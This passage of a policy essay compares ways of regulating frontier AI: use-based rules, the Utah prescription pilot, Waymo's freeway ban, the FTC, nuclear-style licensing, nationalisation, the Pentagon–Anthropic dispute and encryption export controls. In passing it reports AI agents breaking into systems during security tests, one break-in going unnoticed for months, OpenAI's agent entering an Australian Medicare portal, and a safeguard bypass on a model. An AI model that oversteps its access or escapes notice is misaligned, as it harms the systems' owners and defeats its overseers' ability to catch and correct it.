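100 million × 3.15 million × 1,000 × $0.10 / 1 million ≈ $32 billion,

and he expects the price to fall tenfold each year. Licensing developers would do nothing about this, because a licensed model can watch cameras as well as an unlicensed one. Only a rule on the use, binding on the government itself, would help.

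Patel says he would change his mind if only one company could build such systems and might use them to take over the world. At the end of 2026, at least two companies were at the frontier and several more were close behind.

### Sinofsky and Thompson: wait for real problems

Sinofsky and Thompson were attacking President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Among much else, it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data. Sinofsky asks readers to imagine that a government in the 1970s had capped the speed of microprocessors or the size of databases, with IBM helping to write the rules. Instead, he writes, "We regulated problems we knew about". He thinks existing law covers every use of AI. For example, a doctor who makes a bad diagnosis can't escape liability by blaming the computer.

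Thompson adds an argument about motives. He counted the signatures on the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement and found 81 from Google, 30 from OpenAI and 15 from Anthropic. Meta had two, both from junior employees, and Apple and Amazon had none. He infers that the early leaders gain most from alarm, because regulation would hold back their competitors. We would also expect this pattern if the people building the most capable models were the most worried about them.

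Sinofsky was right that a fixed number would quickly become outdated. His examples were limits that technology outgrew, such as the maximum size of a spreadsheet, whereas the 10^26 threshold became outdated because training became more efficient. By 2026, some of the Anthropic models that advanced the frontier fell below the threshold. But both writers made the order sound stricter than it was. Thompson described a system of registration and approval, whereas the order only required developers to report their training plans and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

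Their argument for waiting has also weakened with time. Sinofsky wrote in 2023 that AI had no products on the market and so no problems there to regulate. By late 2026 attackers were using AI agents to break into companies, so governments had real problems to address. He had not changed his position by July. In *Steven Sinofsky* (Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), an interview for Andreessen Horowitz, he argues that governments are still rushing to regulate something they don't fully understand.

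Sinofsky's historical examples are selective. He cites microprocessors, databases and the internet, where the pessimists were mostly wrong. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee agreed that many such warnings had failed but added that nuclear weapons turned out to be real, according to testimony on openparliament.ca. Pixel Envy's *On Steven Sinofsky’s Post on Regulating A.I* quotes the writer Ian Betteridge, who replied that hardly any field of research is completely unregulated and gave the example of someone who wants to run an experimental reactor.

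### Narayanan and Kapoor: resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case for regulating uses. They reject nonproliferation, their term for any policy that limits who can have powerful AI, such as licences, chip export controls and bans on open-weight models. They would instead build resilience, so that society suffers less damage when something goes wrong. To guard against engineered diseases, for example, they would check orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

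Their 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, relies on the history of internet security. Worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and the industry responded with better browsers, faster patching and rewards for people who reported bugs. It also used fuzzers, programs that feed another program huge numbers of odd inputs until it crashes. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no human can match. Although anyone could download them, they helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the change was painful and that teenagers brought down major websites during it.

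They call a government measure more "extraordinary" the more it acts on predicted harm, burdens people who didn't cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Asking developers to volunteer for tests before release is not very extraordinary by this definition, and they accept that the tests could give defenders time to prepare. They also concede that some of their own proposals, such as encouraging open models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

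"AI as Normal Technology" (2025) assumes that people will notice when an AI system misbehaves, and that assumption has held up badly. The paper says that a robot that tried to steal paperclips would face "immediate shutdown and redesign", and that companies give a system important work only after it has behaved well in less important work. But in January 2026 one of Anthropic's models carried out a break-in that the company didn't identify until August. The damage was limited, as the paper would predict, but nobody shut the model down because the break-in had gone unnoticed.

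Resilience also needs a capable government. Congress has to provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and thousands of schools, hospitals and power companies have to improve their defences. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the US government is poor at this kind of work, and that restrictions on AI companies are tempting because a president can impose them alone. If the government doesn't improve, the country could reject restrictions and still fail to build resilience.

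### One model, thousands of uses

Another witness told the Canadian committee that regulating a general model one use at a time is a "losing game of whac-a-mole" (openparliament.ca). The witness wanted to regulate applications for most risks and the model itself for the most extreme ones. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that relying on the model creates a single point of failure. When most of the world's computers ran Windows, one worm could attack them all.

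Suppose 10,000 businesses offer products built on AI, and each has a 1% chance of leaving a dangerous ability unguarded. If they protect themselves independently, about 100 will be exposed. If they all depend on one developer's safeguard, which also has a 1% chance of failing, the average number exposed is still 100, but there is a 99% chance that none is exposed and a 1% chance that all 10,000 are.

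For harms that add up, such as stolen passwords, 100 exposed businesses are easier to cope with than a small chance of 10,000. But if the ability is designing a contagious virus, an attacker needs only one exposed product. The chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.99^10,000,

which is almost exactly 1 when the businesses protect themselves separately, against 1 in 100 with the shared safeguard. A safeguard in the model is therefore much better against the worst misuse, as long as attackers can't download an equally capable model and remove the safeguard.

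Critics also object that some harm is irreversible, so a prosecution or a lawsuit comes too late. This objection applies to the way governments treated personal computing but not to all use-based regulation, since a permit or a check on DNA orders applies before any harm occurs. Such measures require somebody to identify the dangerous use in advance, which can be difficult even for the developer of a general model.

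Users are also harder to police than developers. A handful of companies train frontier models, while more than a billion people use AI, and a hacker can work from a country that won't prosecute. Supporters of use-based rules reply that policing developers won't stop criminals either once open-weight models catch up, because criminals will use those instead. This argument is stronger for abilities that are already widespread than for the newest ones, which only a few companies have for the first several months.

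### Utah's AI prescriptions

Utah's approach to AI prescriptions shows how careful use-based regulation can be. The law doesn't normally let AI handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its own requirements and the FDA signalled that it wouldn't intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). A pilot with the company Doctronic began with refills for chronic conditions. In October 2026, the state also let Nolla Health's AI write initial prescriptions for acne, for patients who pay at least $4.99 a month, according to Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026).

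The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the limits on Nolla. The AI may prescribe only certain creams and gels, and only to adults without severe acne. At first, two doctors must approve every prescription. If doctors and the AI agree at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases, and the AI never misses a case it should have refused, the company can apply to have doctors review prescriptions after they are issued. Later, doctors may review only a sample of at least 10%. After a serious incident, doctors must again approve every prescription. Patients can still sue, and the company must carry malpractice insurance or self-insure.

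In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), on the ground that a doctor was still checking every refill. The law firm Hooper Lundy notes that the incidents reported so far posed at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk to patients.

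The harder question is how much evidence justifies removing the doctor. Doctronic could originally move to the next stage after 250 prescriptions in total, though its list of medicines was long. Utah now requires 250 for each group of medicines. Even if none of those 250 contains a serious error, the true error rate p could be as high as the solution of

(1 − p)^250 = 0.05,

or about 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence. Over 100,000 refills that would be 1,200 serious errors, so the later checks matter as much as the first stage.

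The pilot rules could prevent most harm from a bad acne prescription, because a doctor can catch the mistake or the patient can stop using the cream, but they could do nothing about someone who asks the same kind of model for help with a pathogen. The Utah office says it is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. Developers can't choose among uses this way when they release a general model, because the safe and dangerous uses come together.

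### Waymo on the freeway

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. The department found "an imminent hazard to public safety" after cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Another car had tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order changed Waymo's permits for both passenger service and driverless testing.

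The restriction was narrow, and the cars kept running on city streets. That seems sensible, because a ban on the whole service might have caused more injuries than it prevented. Fortune reported in November that Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than with comparable human drivers.

California could act quickly because it was licensing a use. Waymo already needed a permit, and the state knew who operated every car. The state could not have prevented the first drive into a construction zone without knowing that the software would make that mistake, and its order applied only in California. Waymo chose to pause freeway rides elsewhere too. The company had offered them in five of its 13 areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). If thousands of people had been running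 copies of the software on their own cars, no single company could have stopped them all.

### The Federal Trade Commission and old consumer law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, is testing Sinofsky's claim that existing law is enough. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) reported that the commission was investigating possible consumer protection violations. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

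The commission can act against deceptive practices, such as a misleading claim that matters to consumers. It can also act against unfair practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Neither rule mentions AI, and both apply to developers as well as to the companies that build on their models.

These powers sometimes work before anyone is hurt. In 2002 the commission knew of no break-in at Passport, a Microsoft service that stored people's passwords and card details, but it still accused Microsoft of overstating the service's security. Microsoft accepted a 20-year order to run a security programme with regular outside audits. The commission could similarly act against an AI developer that advertised safeguards it didn't have.

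However, a deception case requires a misleading claim, so a developer that publishes a lot about its safety measures takes a greater legal risk than one that says nothing. The commission also can't usually fine a company for a first violation of these rules. And it would struggle to use them on behalf of the Australian agency whose Medicare portal OpenAI's agent entered, because the agency was not a consumer and had not relied on any promise from OpenAI. An earlier order requiring OpenAI to report such incidents promptly might have eliminated most of the 83-day delay before the agency heard about the breach, but it would not have prevented the breach.

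## Licensing and state ownership: what the nuclear comparison implies

Officials can use consumer law to punish a developer that breaks its safety promises, but not to decide whether anyone should build a model. Since 1954, American officials have had the power to decide whether a private company may build a nuclear reactor. For the eight years before that, the government owned the nuclear industry.

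### From state ownership to licences

The U.S. government had paid for the country's nuclear industry during the war, so it did not have to seize one in 1946. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* called for "Government control of the production, ownership, and use of fissionable material", the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. A new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took ownership of this material and the plants that made it. Companies could take part only as contractors. General Electric, for example, ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State but did not own the reactors or the plutonium.

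By 1954 President Eisenhower wanted private investors to help pay for nuclear power stations. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let companies build and own reactors if they had a licence, but section 52 kept the fuel in government ownership, so utilities had to lease it. Congress let companies own the fuel from 1964, and under a provision reproduced by CustomsMobile, this did not reduce the commission's power to regulate. The government gave up ownership of reactors and then of fuel, but kept control of both. Anyone who wants to nationalise AI developers has to explain what state ownership would add to that kind of control.

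The Atomic Energy Commission had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it, and problems with safety and oversight followed, according to EBSCO. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave licensing to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has no duty to promote the industry. AI testing in the United States has a similar conflict of interest. CAISI, which evaluates models for dangerous abilities, is part of the Commerce Department, whose main job is to help American business.

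### How a reactor gets its licence

The two new reactors at Plant Vogtle in Georgia went through the whole process.

1. **Application.** The company submits a safety analysis, an environmental report, emergency plans and evidence that it can pay for the plant. Vogtle's owners applied in March 2008.
2. **Review.** The regulator's engineers question the company and check its calculations, an independent committee of experts gives its own opinion, and there is a public hearing. The commissioners approved Vogtle by four votes to one in February 2012.
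3. **Construction.** Inspectors visit the site, and the company needs permission to change important safety features. Each Vogtle reactor had to pass nearly 400 agreed checks before its owners could load fuel.
4. **Operation.** A licence lasts up to 40 years, and the company can apply to extend it by 20 years at a time. The people at the reactor controls need licences of their own.
5. **Inspection.** At least two government inspectors work at each plant full time. They normally move on within seven years so that they don't become too close to the staff.
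6. **Shutdown.** The commission can order a plant to close immediately. In March 1987 it closed Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty, and the plant stayed shut for about two years.

Companies once needed one permit to build a reactor and a second to run it, so they could finish a plant and still be unable to use it. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and never sold commercial power, largely because local officials refused to take part in evacuation planning. The Vogtle plant's owners avoided this risk with a combined licence, which settles most questions before construction starts. This makes sense for reactors because engineers can predict from a reactor's design how it will behave. Nobody can predict how an AI model will behave before training it, so AI developers would face the older, riskier arrangement,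 in which they could train a model and then be refused permission to release it.

### Who pays for a disaster

In the 1950s, insurers would cover only a small part of the worst possible reactor accident, and companies would not build reactors without protection from unlimited lawsuits. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped what they could owe. Today each site carries $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. With 95 reactors, the total available is

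$0.5 billion + 95 × $0.166 billion ≈ $16.3 billion.

Victims of a nuclear accident depend on Congress for compensation above the American liability cap. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that the Fukushima disaster would cost about $190 billion, nearly twelve times that cap.

In 2024, Cristian Trout, who researches insurance for AI, proposed a version of the nuclear liability rules for frontier developers. They would have to carry insurance and pay for a catastrophe, up to a limit, even if they had not been careless. If developers also shared costs as reactor owners do, each would have a reason to care about its rivals' safety. But there are few developers to share the cost, and if there were five, each would have to promise about $3.3 billion to match the nuclear pool. That share is still less than 5% of what Anthropic owes for computing in a single year, though.

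The case for capping liability is weaker for AI than it was for nuclear reactors. Congress capped liability because companies would not otherwise build reactors, whereas AI developers are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars without a cap. A low cap would also give them less reason to prevent the largest disasters.

### Permission to train, permission to release

| Reactor rule | Equivalent for frontier AI | Main difficulty |
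|---|---|---|
| Permit to build | Permission to train a model | Nobody knows what the model can do until it exists |
| Licence to operate | Permission to release it | Models may behave differently in tests and in real use |
| Resident inspectors | Officials working inside the developer | Developers want to hire the same experts |
| Shutdown order | Order to withdraw a model | It can't reach copies that people have downloaded |

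The bill closest to reactor licensing is from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, and some violations could carry 20 years in prison (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Developers would also have to give the department complete access to their computer systems and data centres (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*), much as reactor owners do for resident inspectors. Several employees of leading developers support the bill. It had little chance in the Republican Congress of 2026, and although Democrats won the midterms, President Trump has resisted calls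 for more oversight.

The bill would also ban superintelligence permanently. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) defines the term to include any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks. Some models already on sale arguably do this, so a court might decide that the ban covers products in everyday use. Congress had an easier job defining what to control in 1946, because a chemist can test whether a sample contains plutonium.

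Other proposals would give officials narrower powers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would let the government stop a release, impose a duty of care on developers and override state AI laws. If officials are slow or undecided, a model that needs a licence stays unreleased, whereas one that they only have the power to block goes on sale. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security issue an order like the one that closed Peach Bottom, requiring a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies.

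The Trump administration rejected licensing in a June 2026 executive order and chose voluntary testing before release. But The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* reports that the government then had temporary restrictions placed on access to Anthropic's Fable 5, because it believed someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic said the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. It was unclear which official had the authority to decide, which a licensing law would at least have settled in advance.

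### The case for a licence and the objections

Licensing requires the developer to prove that a model is safe enough. Without it, an official who suspects a danger has to find the evidence from outside the company, often after the model has been released. That delay matters because lawsuits do little to deter the largest disasters.

The licence also has to cover testing, because a rule about releases would not have prevented the 2026 break-ins that happened during security tests. A resident inspector could have asked Anthropic to confirm that the test environment was cut off from the internet, and that simple check might have prevented all four of the company's incidents.

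Critics object that licences protect the companies that already have them. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation for this reason. For AI, the delay would probably harm newcomers more than the fee. A startup with $2 billion and no revenue that spends $200 million a month would use up more than half of its money during a six-month review. Anthropic could keep selling its previous model while it waited. Deadlines for officials would reduce this advantage but not remove it.

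Regulators may also lack the knowledge to judge an application. The main federal pay scale stops at just under $200,000, far less than OpenAI and Anthropic pay even junior researchers. Nuclear regulators have a similar problem, which they partly solve by making the applicant do the analysis and hiring national laboratories to check it. But they have decades of experience with one main type of reactor, while AI regulators would be learning about models that developers replace within months.

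Licensing might also keep the technology from changing. American reactor rules developed around designs cooled by ordinary water, and companies with other designs have had trouble fitting them. Even NuScale, whose small reactor uses ordinary water, says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work preparing its design for review. The review took about three and a half years. Licensing requires so much paperwork that some companies hope to use language models to draft it, a practice Guerra and Khlaaf examine in a report for the AI Now Institute.

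In May 2025 Trump ordered the commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months. That would still be very slow for AI. If training becomes six times more efficient each year, as Epoch AI estimates, then after 18 months an unlicensed rival could match the model under review with

1 / 6^1.5 ≈ 1/15

of the computing. A workable licence for AI would need a decision in weeks. Officials could manage that only if they had followed the model throughout its training, which is another reason to station inspectors at the developer.

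### How much regulation added to nuclear costs

Andreessen blames regulators for the country's failure to build the thousand nuclear plants Nixon wanted. Regulation did make plants more expensive. Charles Komanoff, an energy analyst, found in 1981 that the cost of building American nuclear plants had risen about 140% after inflation between 1971 and 1978, twice the increase for coal plants. He traced much of the rise to stricter safety standards. New rules often applied to plants already under construction, so builders had to redo finished work. Delays also added interest charges, even when nobody was working. At 10% interest, an owner who had already spent $3 billion paid another $300 million for each extra year.

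Later research gives other causes more weight. In 2020, Philip Eash-Gates, Jessika Trancik and colleagues analyzed the costs of American nuclear plants and found that "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, accounted for more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. In some recent projects, workers were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected. Regulation may still have caused some of the soft costs, since stricter quality checks need more supervisors.

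South Korea also licenses its reactors, but a 2016 study by Jessica Lovering and colleagues found that construction there had become cheaper over several decades. Korean companies repeatedly built similar designs with experienced teams. Other researchers have questioned the Korean figures, which came from the industry.

Demand matters even more for Andreessen's claim. In the early 1970s, American electricity use was growing by about 7% a year. At that rate, the country would have used

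1.07^27 ≈ 6.2

times as much in 2000 as in 1973. It used only twice as much. Utilities began cancelling reactors in the mid-1970s, several years before the accident at Three Mile Island, because they no longer needed them. Even with lighter regulation, the country would have had little use for a thousand plants.

Nobody has produced a reliable figure for regulation's share of the cost of building reactors, but the history suggests that changing the rules during a project is particularly expensive. Such changes should matter less for AI, because a training run lasts months while a reactor takes many years to build. Nuclear costs are therefore better evidence against unstable rules than against licensing AI.

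### A Manhattan Project for AI

Some people want the government to lead AI development, as it led the wartime bomb project. In its 2024 report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence, as Gibbons notes. The commission wanted the government to sign long contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies and give them priority for supplies, but it did not propose that the state own the result.

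The Trump administration has used the same comparison. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". That November Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which combines the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data with technology from private companies. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* argues that the army should help with the new effort, because in the 1940s it built and guarded the secret sites where the scientists worked.

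Critics say the comparison hides a difference in ownership. CAFE points out that the government owned the bomb, while the Genesis Mission's private partners will share in the benefits on terms not yet settled. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post says the American state has declined from an owner to "a mere tenant". The historian Adam Tooze writes in Caixin's *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* (2026) that AI came out of the private sector, from the commercial logic behind search engines and advertising. In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) also thinks such comparisons are falsely comforting, because everyone knows that the nuclear arms race ended without a nuclear war.

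The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $36 billion in today's money. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together now spend that much on capital investment about every 18 days. A government AI project that excluded these companies would have to match their spending, and one that included them would depend on their data centres and staff.

Still, a state project could guard model weights better than most companies do, and it could slow down without losing customers to a domestic rival. But other countries would take it as a sign that the United States was seeking a decisive lead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang oppose an AI Manhattan Project in "Superintelligence Strategy" because they expect China to respond with sabotage or a project of its own.

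Gibbons, a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons, argues that the Manhattan Project framing is one of the nuclear ideas misdirecting AI policy. She thinks the government needs space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. A crash programme is meant to produce advanced AI sooner, which would leave the government less time.

### Nationalisation

Nationalisation would go further than a project run through contracts, because the state would take over the developers. According to the Cairo Review, a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, and Trump has shown interest in government stakes in the leading developers. His administration has already taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel.

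The case for a takeover depends on AI becoming as powerful as nuclear weapons. Ben Thompson, whose argument Patel was answering, writes that to the extent AI reaches that level, Anthropic is "building a power base that potentially rivals the U.S. military" (quoted in Gruber, 2026). Thompson adds that today's models are clearly not that powerful, so the argument is about what AI may become.

A government takeover would be much harder now than it was in 1946. The Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and Anthropic and OpenAI are together worth about $2.45 trillion, more than a third of annual federal spending. The president also could not easily act alone. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills, even during the Korean War. Researchers can also resign, so the government might buy a developer and lose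 the people who knew how to build its next model. According to the Cairo Review, the same risk discourages a takeover in China, where officials could carry one out far more easily.

The Cairo Review therefore expects "soft" nationalisation, in which developers stay private but the state gains early access to models, a say over releases and priority in a crisis. This arrangement resembles the one for American reactors after 1954, but officials have so far improvised it without a comparable law.

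### A decision in one person's hands

Gibbons finds one nuclear comparison useful. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement, and she likens this to Altman or Amodei deciding to release a model. A release could enable other people to do great harm later, though it wouldn't kill millions within half an hour as a nuclear launch could. Some members of Congress want to limit the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to approve a launch. Gibbons thinks the concern about giving one person so much responsibility also applies to AI.

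If a president decides not to launch, there is no launch, but if Amodei decides not to release a dangerous model, another developer may release a similar one a few months later. A release is also easier to reverse than a launch, as long as the weights stay on the developer's servers. Company heads face some checks, such as their boards and Anthropic's trust, but these don't have to answer to the public.

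A licence would require a second person to agree to a release, while state ownership might only change who makes the decision. When Congress transferred the atomic bomb from the generals to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, one person still ended up with the power to use it. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 let the president direct the commission to deliver bombs to the armed forces. *The President and the Bomb* notes that people often cite the act as the only formal statutory basis for the president's launch authority, although it has no provision on using the weapons.

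### The Pentagon and Anthropic

No US law requires a licence for AI, but the government can already pressure developers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how it pressured Anthropic. Defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

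On 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The second threat came close to nationalisation, since the state would have controlled the product without buying the company. Anthropic refused. Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

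As Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief, the Pentagon issued two designations under different laws, so two courts heard the dispute. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond. The Pentagon first relied on the claim that Anthropic could secretly reach its models after delivery. It later backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are opaque. Lin also noted that Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national security a few days before calling it a threat.

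The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority found that the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in Claude's continued use in its systems (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had called the Pentagon's action "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May (Whitford, 2026).

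The Pentagon's defenders say an army must be able to rely on its suppliers. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business, but argues that commanders face serious uncertainty if a supplier they depend on reserves control over lawful military uses. Anthropic's lawyer answered that the government can choose not to buy the model, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). In October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, warning in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks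 the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because that court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

Thayer's argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but a much weaker reason to stop a contractor from using Claude for work unrelated to defence, as Hegseth's broader order did. The appeals court upheld a narrower exclusion, covering the department's own information systems and its contractors' work on them.

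A licensing law could limit this kind of pressure or increase it. An applicant for a reactor licence gets written reasons, a chance to answer objections and a right of appeal, whereas Anthropic learned of Hegseth's formal decision by email the day after he made it. But under the Sanders-Casar bill, one cabinet secretary would decide which AI counts as "advanced" and therefore needs approval. A future secretary could threaten to withhold it from a developer that refused a military contract.

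## Secrecy and export control: can a state hold back software?

In June 2026 the US government took two AI models off the market without a licensing law. It used export controls, which bar companies from sending items such as missile parts or centrifuges abroad without permission. But AI models are software, and earlier US attempts to keep software in the country had worked poorly.

### Information that is secret from birth

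Information in the United States normally becomes secret when an official classifies it, and officials can classify only what the government owns, produces or controls. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made an exception for nuclear weapons by creating a category called restricted data. Since 1954 this category has covered "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of bomb material, and the use of that material to produce energy. Such data is secret from the moment it exists, unless officials declassify it. On the government's reading, a physicist who works out a bomb design independently may not publish it. Anyone who discloses restricted data to harm the United States can go to prison for life.

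The Progressive, a magazine in Wisconsin, tested this law in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with no security clearance, had worked out the main principles of the hydrogen bomb from encyclopedias, public documents, interviews and tours of weapons factories. The editors wanted to show that secrecy was stifling debate about the arms race. When they sent a draft to the Energy Department for checking, officials said it contained restricted data and offered to rewrite it. The editors refused, and the government sued. Judge Robert Warren warned that a mistaken ruling against the government could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", and on 26 March he forbade publication while the case went on.

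His injunction lasted less than six months. One of the magazine's supporters found that the library at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory had mistakenly put a report with similar details on its open shelves. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected nuclear documents as a hobby, described the bomb's workings in a letter to a senator, and a newspaper in Madison printed the letter on 16 September. The government dropped its case the next day, and The Progressive published Morland's article that November. No appeals court decided whether the government can ban an idea that a private citizen has put together from public sources.

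No public evidence shows that the article helped anyone build a bomb. A hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb to set it off, and an atomic bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both materials were scarce, which still limited who could build a bomb after secrecy failed.

### Andreessen's claim about physics

In Andreessen's story, officials said they could classify AI's mathematics as the government had once classified physics. The story is partly right about the history. The government did claim control of some subjects, whoever did the research. It classified research on gas centrifuges in 1960, including work by private companies, and kept much of its laser fusion research secret until the 1990s.

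But nuclear secrecy did not take whole areas of physics out of open research. Within a week of Hiroshima, the US Army released the Smyth report, a long account of the science behind the bomb. Universities taught nuclear physics and published research on it throughout the Cold War, and in 1955 American scientists presented much formerly secret reactor research at a conference in Geneva. The secrets were mostly about how to engineer weapons and bomb material.

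Officials would also need a new law to do this to AI, because restricted data covers only nuclear subjects. The closest existing law is the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the government forbid inventors to disclose the contents of their patent applications. In 1978 the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, obtained such an order for a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin. The agency backed down within months after academics protested. The act does not stop researchers from simply publishing a paper, as Google's researchers did in 2017 with the design behind today's language models. An official may well have said what Andreessen remembers, but the remark exaggerates what happened to physics, and no existing law would have let the official carry out the threat.

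### When encryption counted as a weapon

Until the end of 1996, the United States listed most strong encryption software as a munition, alongside tanks and missiles. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Each extra binary digit (bit) in the key doubles the number of keys an attacker might have to try. From 1992 the government readily approved exports of programs with 40-bit keys, which allow

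2^40 ≈ 1.1 trillion

possibilities. Netscape therefore offered a 128-bit browser in the United States and a 40-bit one abroad. In August 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke one of the 40-bit keys in eight days using about 120 computers. A 128-bit key would have taken 2^88, or about 3 × 10^26, times as long.

The limits did not stop strong encryption from reaching foreigners. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case without charges. In 1997 his company printed the code of a new version in books, which the export rules did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries.

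American companies were losing sales under U.S. export controls on encryption. *Demystifying U.S. Encryption Export Controls* (1996), a law review article, described a growing commercial need for strong encryption. The controls also weakened security for Americans. Many websites and browsers still supported the weaker keys once required for exports, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick them into using those keys.

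Daniel Bernstein challenged the controls in court in 1995. As a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, he had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department had told him that he needed a licence to publish it. A federal judge ruled that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech protected by the First Amendment. An appeals court panel agreed by two votes to one in May 1999. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but in January 2000 the government relaxed the rules. Companies could now sell ordinary products with keys of any length to most countries after a single review, and programmers could post source code online if they notified the government. The appeals court never issued a final ruling. In April 2000 another appeals court held, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, that the First Amendment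 protects source code.

Supporters could argue that the controls delayed the routine use of strong encryption for several years, which made foreign messages easier to intercept. That may have been of some value to the NSA. But the delay depended on foreign companies being slow to write their own software, and they faced no physical obstacle comparable to a shortage of plutonium.

### Computers that kept passing the limit

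The United States also limited exports of powerful computers, partly because foreign governments could use them to design nuclear weapons. Officials rated each machine in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From 1996, a company needed a licence to sell a computer rated above 2,000 MTOPS to a military buyer in certain countries, including China and Russia. Civilian buyers in those countries had a higher limit until August 2000, when the same limit began to apply to both.

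| Date of announcement | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 |
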